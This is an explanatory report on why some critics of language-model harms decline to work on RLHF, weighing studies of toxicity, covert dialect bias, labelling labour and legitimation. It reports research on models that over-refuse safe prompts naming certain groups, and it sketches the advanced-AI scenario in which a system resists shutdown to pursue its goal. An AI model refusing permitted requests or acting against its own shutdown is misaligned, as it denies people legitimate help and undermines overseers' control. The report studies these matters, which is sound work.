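# Why some critics of language-model harms refuse to work on RLHF or on advanced-AI risk, and the arguments on each side

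## The critics, the training method and the apparent contradiction

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT use that ability to write. Researchers have documented harms from these systems, including racist output, false statements that read like fact, and badly paid work behind the scenes. Companies reduce some of the bad output with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Some prominent critics of language models want no part in improving them, which can seem contradictory because RLHF reduces some of the toxic and false text they object to. Some also reject the worry that far more capable AI could one day escape human control.

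In this report, "harm critics" are people who criticise language models mainly for present harms, meaning harms from systems already in use. Some of them refuse to work on RLHF, which looks inconsistent to their opponents. These critics think the trouble lies in who builds the systems, from what data and for whose profit, so training a model to give politer answers would leave most of it in place.

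### What the critics objected to

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in March 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models had become too big. The paper gave the harm critics their best-known phrase. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical-AI team until a dispute over the paper ended her time there. The byline also lists Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". In the slides for a later talk, also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) gave the latter name as Margaret Mitchell and added Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson as collaborators who are not in the byline.

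"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" calls a language model a parrot because it strings together sequences of words according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning because they habitually assume that fluent language comes from a speaker. The model's text has no speaker, so nobody is accountable for whether the text is true.

Some of the harms on their list come from building the models. The authors cited an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for a good network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That is an extreme case, since a single training run of BERT, an earlier and smaller model, took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. The authors were more concerned with who is harmed. They pointed out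 that people in the Maldives may lose their country to rising seas while companies train ever larger models in English and nothing comparable in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives.

Other harms come from the data. OpenAI assembled the training text for GPT-2, a 2019 model, by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Cleaning the data can make this imbalance worse. The builders of one large web collection removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex. Such a filter catches pornography and some hate speech, but it also removes pages that gay and transgender people wrote for each other. A technical fix for offensive text can therefore silence some of the people it should protect, and harm critics suspect that RLHF can do the same.

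Bender and colleagues also warned of harms from using the models, which they expected to repeat stereotypes, leak personal details from their training text and give extremists an easy source of recruiting material. They described a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". That case involved a translation system and a very short phrase, and several of the other harms were forecasts when the paper appeared, twenty months before ChatGPT.

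Nearly all their remedies apply before anyone trains a model. They recommended that researchers collect only as much data as they can document, report energy costs, and consult the people a system will affect. They also recommended "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. But the paper is less absolute than its reputation, and it doesn't rule out fixing a model that already exists. The authors accepted that large models might prove essential for speech recognition, which can provide captions for deaf people, and explicitly called for research into reducing harm in such cases. They also asked whether developers could watermark machine-written text so that others could detect it.

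"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" contains one warning that applies directly to chatbots. It calls work on "synthetic human behavior" a "bright line" in ethical AI development and says researchers need to understand the effects of that work before going ahead.

### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a base model, a language model that has been trained on text but not yet on human judgements. A base model continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

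Engineers usually begin by having people write good answers to sample prompts and training the model to imitate them. The model then produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the best one. Raters make many thousands of these comparisons. Having people judge every answer during training would be too expensive, so the engineers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

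The link between scores and human choices is a short formula. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73 times in 100. If the rater chooses A, training pushes the two scores slightly further apart, with a push proportional to 0.27. If the rater chooses B, training pushes the scores closer together, with a stronger push proportional to 0.73, because that choice was more surprising.

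Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing, and a high score means "better than the alternatives" rather than "good". The formula also treats a principled minority the same as careless raters. If 27 raters in 100 choose B because A insults them, the scores are the same as if those 27 had chosen B by mistake.

The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people, and a language model that chases its scores without restraint can end up writing strange text that happens to score well. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. Training looks for the model that makes the following as large as possible, on average over its answers y:

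r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how strict the penalty is. If the starting model gives an answer once in 100 tries and the new one gives it 20 times in 100, the ratio is 20 and its logarithm is about 3.0. With β at 0.1, the penalty lowers that answer's score by 0.3. A larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model, which limits how far it can follow the raters.

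No term in either formula stands for truth, fairness or safety. Those qualities enter only so far as raters notice them and reward them.

AI Now Institute's *America Already Has an AI Underclass* says that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies all use RLHF, and that human feedback is much of the reason ChatGPT seems like a person to talk to. The 2024 preprint *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* likewise describes more "natural-sounding" text as an aim of RLHF.

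This makes the apparent contradiction less puzzling. For a critic whose main complaint is that a chatbot insults people, RLHF is a partial remedy, and declining to work on it leaves users exposed to insults it might have prevented. Bender and colleagues also objected that fluent text misleads people into trusting a program that nobody is accountable for. RLHF could worsen that problem by making the text more natural, even while it removes the slurs. How a critic should feel about RLHF depends on which effect is larger.

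### The other worry

Advanced-AI risk is the possibility that AI far more capable than today's escapes human control or causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to shape the idea. In the standard scenario, developers build a system that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks (artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though definitions vary) and then far surpasses them. They give it a goal that only roughly matches what they want. The system pursues the goal as stated, and because it can't achieve that goal if it is switched off, it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. The usual example is a factory AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the solar system into them.

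Part of the early work on RLHF came from OpenAI researchers who worried about advanced AI and, from 2017, treated human feedback as a step towards supervising it. But raters can reward only what they can judge, and a system that outperforms them will produce work they can't check. So many people who fear advanced AI also think RLHF is not enough, for reasons that have little to do with bias or labour.

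### Three positions that opponents run together

Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Helpful, harmless, honest?* that RLHF is inadequate. They examine attempts to align language models with human values through human or AI feedback and set out the social and technical limits of the approach. An engineer could agree with all of this and still work on RLHF. The 2024 preprint, which makes the same critique, ends with a call for a more "nuanced and reflective" use of such methods.

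Bender told a journalist that she had turned down a recruiter from Amazon without asking about the salary. According to *Emily Bender five ways to resist AI*, an account of her advice in the newsletter AI Humanist, she urges people to question AI products that companies push on them and to call out the data theft and exploited labour behind them. Neither her refusal of the job nor this advice is about RLHF in particular. In December 2020, Gebru told MIT Technology Review that ethics researchers inside a company achieve nothing when the people in power have no incentive to change, but she rejected the conclusion that technology companies should have no ethics research. She wanted whistleblower protection, labour protection and outside oversight so that such researchers could do real work.

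*Advanced-AI risk is the wrong subject.* In a joint statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, the researchers listed on the parrots paper called it dangerous to be distracted by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". Gebru has since looked further into the beliefs behind the pursuit of AGI. TIME describes these beliefs as one of the institute's two main research subjects, the other being the poorly paid work on which AI companies depend.

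None of these positions implies another. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone may refuse to work on RLHF because it helps an AI company grow, while someone who finds talk of extinction silly may think RLHF works very well and sell models trained with it. Bender comes closest to holding all of them, since she turned down Amazon and put her name to the DAIR statement, but her turning down Amazon was not an argument about RLHF as a training method.

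The fused version comes largely from opponents, such as Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who spent a year on safety research at OpenAI. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), he wrote that the "ethics" and "alignment" camps despise each other and yet were converging on one "neo-Luddite" conclusion, that generative AI ought to be shut down, kept from the public or at least not scaled further. He counted himself among the moderates resisting that conclusion. Some people in each camp surely did want this, but it overstates the position of the harm critics in general. Gebru was asking for conditions under which ethics researchers could stay inside companies, and the parrots paper allowed for large models in speech recognition.

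### How separate the two fields are

Aaronson had described the hostility a few months earlier, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He gave the lecture in late 2022 to a student club for effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources. He told the students that "AI ethics and AI alignment are two communities that despise each other" and compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python. He used "AI ethics" for people worried about biased models and greedy companies, and "AI alignment" for people worried that a superintelligent machine would destroy the world. He said he was oversimplifying radically, and he had worked on the subject for five months, so his account is best read as one newcomer's impression of the mood just before ChatGPT.

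The two groups shared at least one goal. In the same lecture, Aaronson describes his main project at OpenAI, a watermark for machine-written text, which was one of the remedies that Bender and colleagues had raised the year before. In his scheme, a secret key steers the model's choice among likely next words. The text looks ordinary to a reader, but anyone who holds the key can detect the pattern after a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). Asking another AI to paraphrase the text defeats the watermark.

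Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure the divide in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard loosely relevant papers. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and those that matched both as mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed.

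They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and linked those who had written together. Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation leaves out every link involving a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51% of the network. So the 83.1% seems to cover only collaborations between specialists. It is still a strong tendency, because specialists who chose partners at random would stay inside their field only about half the time.

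The mixed group is also hard to interpret. An author can be placed in it because of word choice alone, since "interpretability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword. "Human feedback" is on the safety list, so a paper criticizing RLHF for its treatment of raters would count as at least partly a safety paper.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety specialist to each ethics specialist. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of those chains, and the best-connected 5% were on 88.1%. (Their July 2026 abstract gives the latter group as 5% of *papers*, but the detailed results count authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% were still on 86.4% of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a normal feature of co-author networks, in which a few prolific people have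 many co-authors, and the divide between the fields adds only about two percentage points.

In their network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% expected if the labels were random. For pairs of ethics specialists, the figure is only 15.0%. By this measure, ethics specialists are slightly further from each other than from people in safety, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a tight ethics camp.

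Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, had already warned against that picture. They reject the stereotype that ethics people care about social harms, attribute them to society and dismiss the excitement about AI, while alignment people care about extinction, treat it as a technical problem and believe the excitement. People also disagree about open models, the power of AI companies and how much anyone can steer a technology, and neither label reliably predicts their answers. Bristow and colleagues did think one difference was real and perhaps fundamental. Alignment researchers generally expect uncontrollable AI to become possible eventually, while ethics researchers generally consider it negligible or impossible for the foreseeable future. Even so, they found that both groups mostly distrust the companies and support many of the same policies.

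That warning applies to the harm critics, who are a smaller and more varied group than the label "AI ethics" suggests. Bender's answer to Amazon is evidence only of Bender's own position. Attributing the same refusal to Gebru, or to the researchers who criticised RLHF in print and asked their colleagues to use it more thoughtfully, would require separate evidence.

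## What RLHF changes in a model and which harms it leaves

The claim that RLHF treats symptoms means that it changes what a model writes without changing what made the model harmful. This is truer of some harms than of others. Anyone can spot a slur by reading a single answer, but a model's tendency to suggest worse jobs for people who write in a certain dialect is visible only when someone compares many answers. The wages of the people who label the data can't be seen in the answers at all.

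A rater compares answers to the same prompt, so the rater can rank an insulting answer lower. To catch the dialect problem, the rater would have to compare the model's answers to the same remark in two dialects. The procedure never presents that comparison, because the two versions of the remark are different prompts.

| Harm | Can RLHF reach it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs, threats, dangerous advice | Yes, in part | A rater can see them in a single answer and mark it down |
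| False statements | Sometimes | It depends on whether the rater can check them |
| Covert bias against a group | Rarely, as companies now practise it | It appears only across answers to different prompts |
| Training text taken without consent | No | Developers collect the text before RLHF starts |
| Badly paid or distressing labelling work | No | RLHF itself needs human labellers |
| Energy used in training | No, though it may save some later | The base model has already used most of it |
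| Concentrated power | No | The company writes the raters' instructions |

The energy entry rests on figures from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human judgements. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, each equal to a day's output from a machine doing a million billion calculations a second. Training it to imitate human answers added 4.9 and reinforcement learning added 60, together less than 2% of the original amount. RLHF can't recover the energy already used, but it adds little to it and may reduce the energy needed to run the model afterwards. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. A company could therefore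 satisfy its users with a far smaller model, although RLHF doesn't require it to use one.

The same paper is unusually open about who had power over the model's behaviour. About 40 contractors did the rating, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom the company had let in from a waiting list. The first people on that list were OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards their contacts. Ouyang and colleagues didn't claim that these were the right people to decide how a model should behave. They also noted that raters agreed only about 73% of the time and that, to save money, usually just one contractor judged each comparison. They suggested that developers might give more weight to raters from a minority when an answer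 affects that minority. That would help raters who would otherwise be outvoted, but the company would still choose the weights.

### What InstructGPT showed about toxicity and bias

OpenAI's team tested toxicity and bias separately and got different results. For toxicity, they gave three models of the same size 1,729 text openings from a public collection of openings that tend to draw out abusive continuations. An automatic scorer and human raters both judged the results. When the prompt also told the model to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

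These results make sense if the model had mainly learned to follow instructions. During training, raters had to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, even when the user wanted something harmful, and OpenAI left the training of refusals to later work. So the 25% figure comes from one early use of RLHF and is not an upper limit on what the method can do. But anyone who asked the model for abusive material could still get it.

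The bias tests used pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as the gender of a pronoun. An unbiased model should find both versions equally likely. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on this measure, and it scored slightly worse with the respectful instruction. The worse score doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyping, because the test measures how strongly a model prefers one sentence, whether or not it is the stereotyped one. The researchers thought the instructed model had become more certain of its choices in general.

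RLHF improved accuracy more clearly. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Feedback probably worked well there because raters can check a summary against its source. Bender and colleagues also listed false statements among the harms of language models, so roughly halving the rate of invented claims on these tasks is evidence against the view that RLHF is purely cosmetic.

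### Prejudice that appears only in comparison

The best-known evidence for the critics' side is about dialect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) uses a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave language models tweets in African American English or standard American English and asked what sort of person would say such a thing, without ever mentioning race. In one version of the test, the two sets of tweets had the same meaning because one was a translation of the other.

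They tested twelve models from five families. When GPT-4 was asked openly about African Americans, its top words included "intelligent" and "brilliant". For speakers of the dialect, they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Across the models, the hidden associations were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded from Americans since such surveys began in 1933. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors didn't produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't explain it.

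Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to make decisions about speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Real courts don't decide cases this way, and because ten of the twelve models had received no training on human feedback, these gaps are little evidence of what RLHF does.

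The 2024 preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained on human feedback. It scored each model's associations with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The open associations rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while the hidden ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be chance. GPT-3.5 was a later model, so other differences between the two may have contributed to these results.

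According to the abstract of the *Nature* version, this kind of training "exacerbate[s] the discrepancy" between the model's open and hidden associations. The gap more than doubled, from about 0.9 to 2.1, because the open associations improved while the hidden ones stayed the same. The wider gap therefore doesn't mean that RLHF made the model more racist.

How much that improvement is worth depends on how the model is used. In a conversation, much of the harm comes from being insulted, so a user who reads "brilliant" instead of "lazy" is better off. When a model screens job applications, nobody reads the model's descriptions of racial groups, and applicants are harmed by its decisions. Politer wording doesn't help them. Hofmann and colleagues point out that it could even hurt them, because developers who test only for open racism may conclude that they have solved the problem and use the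 model to screen applications.

### Tests of newer models

Meta's Llama 3 models give researchers a cleaner comparison than GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. Meta published them both before and after alignment, the stage of training that makes a model follow instructions and observe safety rules, and the two versions share the same original training data. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave both versions of the 70-billion-parameter model 9,232 prompts. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that, for example, "black" goes with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet". Implicit prompts gave it the words and asked it to pair them.

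Explicit bias fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.13% in the aligned one, but implicit bias rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. A model that paired the words at random would score 50% on implicit bias. This result appears to be stronger evidence against RLHF than the dialect study, because the implicit bias grew.

Sun and colleagues looked for the reason inside a smaller Llama 3 model and found that when a prompt is ambiguous, the aligned version tends to process "black" and "white" as colours, while the base version keeps both meanings. They argue that safety training works only when the model processes the prompt as being about race. To test this, they recorded the model's internal activity while it read text plainly about race, then inserted that activity while it processed the ambiguous prompts. Implicit bias in the smaller model dropped from 97.3% to 71.2%, which supports their explanation.

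If the aligned model takes "black" for a colour, the 91.4% may partly reflect old colour symbolism (and the fact that many guns are black) rather than a view of Black people. When the researchers replaced the two words with names that signal race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's implicit bias was 38.5%, which is below the neutral point. For résumés, which have names on them, this result seems more relevant than the 91.4%, and it is much more favourable to alignment.

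A third study, *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), measured explicit bias by having models reflect on their own answers to a test of implicit bias. It reports that alignment suppressed explicit bias effectively but had little effect on implicit bias. With more training data and larger models, explicit bias also fell, while implicit bias grew. All three studies found that alignment greatly reduces open prejudice. They disagree about whether hidden prejudice stays level or rises, and none found that it falls nearly as much.

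There is weaker evidence of a similar pattern in commercial models from 2026. For *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put about 45,000 prompts to seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to test for nine kinds of bias, including caste bias. The researchers all work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products. They report in the abstract that models counter stereotypes when the test is obvious but reproduce them when it isn't.

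The detailed results only partly match the pattern in the abstract. In one of the obvious tests, models chose which of two people should get a position or a resource. On average they refused 16.1% of these prompts, but when they answered, they picked the stereotyped option 98% of the time. On sentence completion, a less obvious test, the figure was 81.5%. GPT-5.4-mini is the study's sharpest example of a gap, but it gave more stereotyped answers on the obvious test (100%) than on the less obvious one (57.4%, where 50% would mean no preference). GPT-5.4-mini also graded the sentence completions, including its own. The pattern in the abstract does fit another obvious test, in which models chose the more plausible of two scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the stereotype only 15.6% of the time on that test.

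Kumar and colleagues had no base models for comparison, so they couldn't isolate the effect of alignment. They treated two versions of xAI's Grok as less aligned because both rarely refused, then took Grok's uniformly high scores as a sign of what happens without alignment, which is close to circular reasoning.

One of their findings is easier to trust. They asked models to fill a blank in a flattering or insulting description with the name of a group. For caste, the models refused 8.7% of the insulting prompts and 1.0% of the flattering ones. For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. Developers have evidently put more effort into training these models not to call a low caste "polluted" than into training them not to call Brahmins, a high caste, "pure". But the models still answered about nine in ten of the insulting prompts, and the completed answers nearly always followed the stereotype.

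The experiment with Llama's internal activity may matter most to the question of who should work on what, because it shows that technical methods can partly repair hidden bias in a trained model without relying on raters to notice it. Critics can cite the evidence on covert bias as a reason to distrust RLHF, but it is a poor reason to refuse all technical work on a trained model.

### When the cure is a refusal

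Companies usually keep the comparisons they train their models on secret. Anthropic published some of its own in 2022 as the Helpful and Harmless dataset, and developers have since trained more than 200 models on it. For the "harmless" part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and then marked which of two replies was more harmful. Anthropic didn't define harm for them because it wanted varied answers.

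Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the conversations that workers had judged the more harmless of a pair. In only 11.8% did the model respond acceptably, by declining or explaining the problem. In 44.5% it was harmless because it said nothing useful, for instance repeating the question or printing symbols. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse. The workers' attempts to provoke the model ranged from prompts about violent crime to asking what it would write in alphabet soup, and every comparison counted equally. The researchers sorted the conversations themselves, with one person per conversation, so the percentages are approximate.

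They then trained three small, older models on the data, choosing them because none had been through much safety training. They used direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from the same comparisons without a separate reward model. After training on the helpful part alone, GPT-2 refused almost nothing. With the harmless part added, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts, but also 34% of safe ones.

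Those mistaken refusals were more common for some groups than for others. In a test of safe prompts that mentioned a group of people, the same model refused 92% of the time when the group was African American and 88% when it was Hispanic, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part of the data, where people were trying to provoke abuse, while "young" and "old" appear more often in the helpful part. The model had apparently learned to treat mentions of certain groups as a sign that a prompt was unsafe. When the researchers removed every conversation that named any of 50 identity groups, GPT-2 refused fewer safe prompts (23%) but also fewer unsafe ones (49%).

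This is close to what harm critics feared. As with the word filter that Bender and colleagues criticised, a measure against abuse shut out some of the people it was meant to protect. The experiment is limited as evidence about current products because the models were tiny by today's standards and a simple search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" decided what counted as a refusal. Some of the apparent safety therefore probably came from apologies for not understanding. The fault also lay partly in the data, and better data could reduce it. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend handling each kind of harm separately, with people who know the subject, instead of bundling them all as "harmlessness". Improving human feedback in this way would require people with the critics' expertise.

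### How much "helpful, honest, harmless" can mean

Companies often say the goal of RLHF is to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers at Anthropic proposed these three terms in 2021 because they were simple and memorable. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues accept that feedback has improved the performance of language models, but argue that the three terms can't support the ethical claims that companies base on them.

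When raters choose between two answers, they pick the less harmful one, which may still be harmful. The audit of Anthropic's data shows how far from harmless the preferred answer can be. Still, even a comparison between two bad answers trains the reward model to favor the better one, and a language model can learn to give better answers than any the raters saw. GPT-2, for example, learned to refuse most unsafe prompts even though few of the preferred answers in the data were proper refusals. But the comparisons can't establish when an answer is good enough to give to the public.

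The objection about honesty is more technical. A person who says "I'm not sure" is reporting on what they know. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that a language model produces those words when they are a likely continuation, and that it cannot examine itself in a way that would tie them to its actual reliability. If raters like modest answers, training will produce more modest phrasing whether or not the model is any less reliable in those cases. InstructGPT offers some support, because OpenAI's team thought it hedged on simple questions because raters had rewarded humility. But the halving of invented claims in summaries suggests that feedback can improve truthfulness when raters have something to check against.

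The criterion "helpful" doesn't specify whom the model helps. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English. A model can answer individual requests very well and still be of little use to people whose languages it handles badly, and no rater looking at one English answer would notice.

Their broadest argument comes from system safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in systems such as aircraft and medical devices. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, wrote of a "curse of flexibility", meaning that software can do so many things that nobody can say exactly what it should do or must never do. An engineer can write safety requirements for a machine that delivers radiation to a tumour, but a general chatbot may be used as a tutor, therapist and programmer on the same afternoon. Whether its answer is safe depends on who is using it and on safeguards around it,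 such as a doctor who checks the advice, and training the model doesn't change these circumstances.

All this is a strong objection to a company that presents RLHF as proof that its product is ethical, but a weaker one to an engineer who claims only to have made a chatbot produce fewer threats. Critics who object to the company's claim are sometimes heard as denying the engineer's, which is supported by good evidence.

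### What the Kenyan workers labelled

The labour complaint usually starts from Perrigo's (2023) TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen workers read them and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some passages described child abuse, torture and suicide in detail. One man called the work "torture" and told Perrigo that he had recurring visions of a scene he had read.

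OpenAI used these workers' labels to build a detector for toxic text. It put the detector into ChatGPT to catch abusive output before users saw it, and also used it to help remove such text from training data. This work was not RLHF, because the workers weren't comparing a chatbot's answers and their labels didn't train a reward model. People often cite the case as evidence about RLHF, but strictly it is evidence about content filtering. If ChatGPT wrote fewer slurs than GPT-3, some of the improvement came from the filter and from cleaner data, so RLHF doesn't deserve all the credit.

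The two kinds of work overlap. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT had to record whether an answer contained sexual or violent content or demeaned a protected group, so they read some of this material too. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies. But neither example shows that RLHF raters in general spend whole shifts reading material like what the Kenyan workers read.

TIME and Sama disagree about pay, workload and counselling. Perrigo used payslips and interviews to put take-home pay at about $1.32 to $2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. Workers told Perrigo they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said it was 70. The four workers he interviewed found the counselling rare and unhelpful, while Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said Sama was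 responsible for pay and mental-health support.

Whichever figures are right, wages were a small part of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama. Leaving tax aside, paying every worker another $2 an hour would have raised that rate by 16%, or by about $32,000 on contracts worth $200,000. The companies could therefore have chosen to pay more, which weakens the claim that improving a model *requires* exploitation. Better pay wouldn't have made the passages easier to read, but shorter shifts and proper counselling might have helped, and those also cost money.

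Critics can answer that companies don't spend such money unless somebody makes them. Timnit Gebru made a version of this argument in a 2022 essay for the magazine *Noema*, written with the sociologist Milagros Miceli and Adrienne Williams, a former Amazon delivery driver. They wrote that exploited labour belongs at the centre of AI ethics and that researchers should support workers who organise across borders. AI companies depend on large numbers of badly paid people, and if those people could refuse work without losing their livelihoods, they could block harmful systems as well as raise their own pay.

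Workers' objections may have stopped an OpenAI project in Nairobi within weeks, but the evidence is mixed. In February 2022 Sama began collecting images for OpenAI, some of them in illegal categories. Sama said that its East African team objected at once, and that it ended the image work immediately and then cancelled all its other work for OpenAI. OpenAI said it had never wanted the illegal material and blamed a miscommunication. But four employees told Perrigo that their managers had attributed the cancellation to an earlier TIME article about Sama's moderators for Facebook, so bad publicity may have mattered more than the staff's objections.

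Either way, most of the workers moved to other tasks without the monthly bonus of about $70 they had received for explicit content, and some lost their jobs. One said that when managers explained that they wanted to protect the workers from such material, "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families." A year later Sama stopped all content moderation, and about 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs.

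The outsourcing firm's refusal took away the work and left nothing in its place, which weakens the case that refusing to take part helps labellers. A researcher in Seattle or New York who declines to work on RLHF has even less effect on a rater's wages, unless the refusal comes with pressure for higher ones. This objection doesn't apply to the *Noema* essay's call for bargaining power, which workers could use to stay in the job on better terms. Facebook's moderators have made some progress towards that. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*, TIME's reporting on them led to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful vote to unionise.

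### When a model does the rating

Companies can also rely less on human raters by having another model compare answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, engineers give a language model instructions and, for example, two summaries of the same article, and ask which is better. Its choices replace the human ones. Anthropic used a version of this for harmlessness, asking a model which reply was less harmful and which a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that ranking answers this way costs a tenth as much as using human raters, and reports that the results are about as good.

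Replacing human raters with a model would address some of the labour concerns but worsen others. A model can read descriptions of abuse all day without recurring visions, so part of the worst work could disappear. Workers would also lose the wages for that work and the leverage that Williams, Miceli and Gebru wanted them to have, since people whom a company no longer needs can't win much by refusing. Whoever writes the rating model's instructions, usually the company's own staff, would have more say over what counts as harm. Critics who objected to the exploitation of raters might welcome the change, but it would strengthen the objection to concentrated power.

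AI raters also make their own mistakes, including treating false statements as true. And if the rating model has the covert associations that Hofmann and colleagues found, it may apply them to every comparison, whereas human raters differ from one another. But a tenfold fall in cost makes it affordable to run some checks that companies could hardly ask people to do at scale. Engineers could rewrite thousands of prompts in a second dialect, have a model compare how speakers of each dialect are treated, and penalise any difference. Training could then reduce at least some covert bias, provided the company wanted to look for it and the rating model didn't have the same bias.

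## How expert help can lend a company credibility

A critic could accept every reported benefit of RLHF and still refuse to work on it because of legitimation, in which expert help makes a company or product look acceptable, so it meets less resistance. On this view, the improvement does damage partly because it is real, since a chatbot that has stopped insulting people is easier to defend in public while the company behind it keeps the same training text, labelling contracts and market power.

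Some critics argue that when an independent expert contributes to a product, the company cites the contribution, and customers and regulators worry less about the product. More people then use it, and the harms that RLHF can't prevent grow as a result.

### What each link needs

An expert can lend a company credibility only if the expert has credibility that the company lacks. A famous critic of the industry brings a lot, while a contractor who rates answers in private or an unknown engineer who tunes a reward model brings almost none. So this argument against working on RLHF is strongest for the few people whose names officials or the public recognise, and much weaker as a reason for everyone to refuse.

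The company then has to cite the expert's contribution in public, and this has to change somebody's decision. A customer who would have bought the product anyway doesn't count, nor does a regulator who never planned to act.

Suppose a chatbot does 100 units of harm a year, 60 of a kind that RLHF can reduce and 40 of a kind that it can't. An expert's help halves the first kind, which leaves 70 units in total. If harm rises in proportion to use, the credibility the expert lends the company would have to increase use by 43% to bring the total back to 100. But any increase in use raises the second kind above 40. Two people could agree on these numbers and still disagree about taking the job, because one cares about total harm and the other about the people who suffer the second kind.

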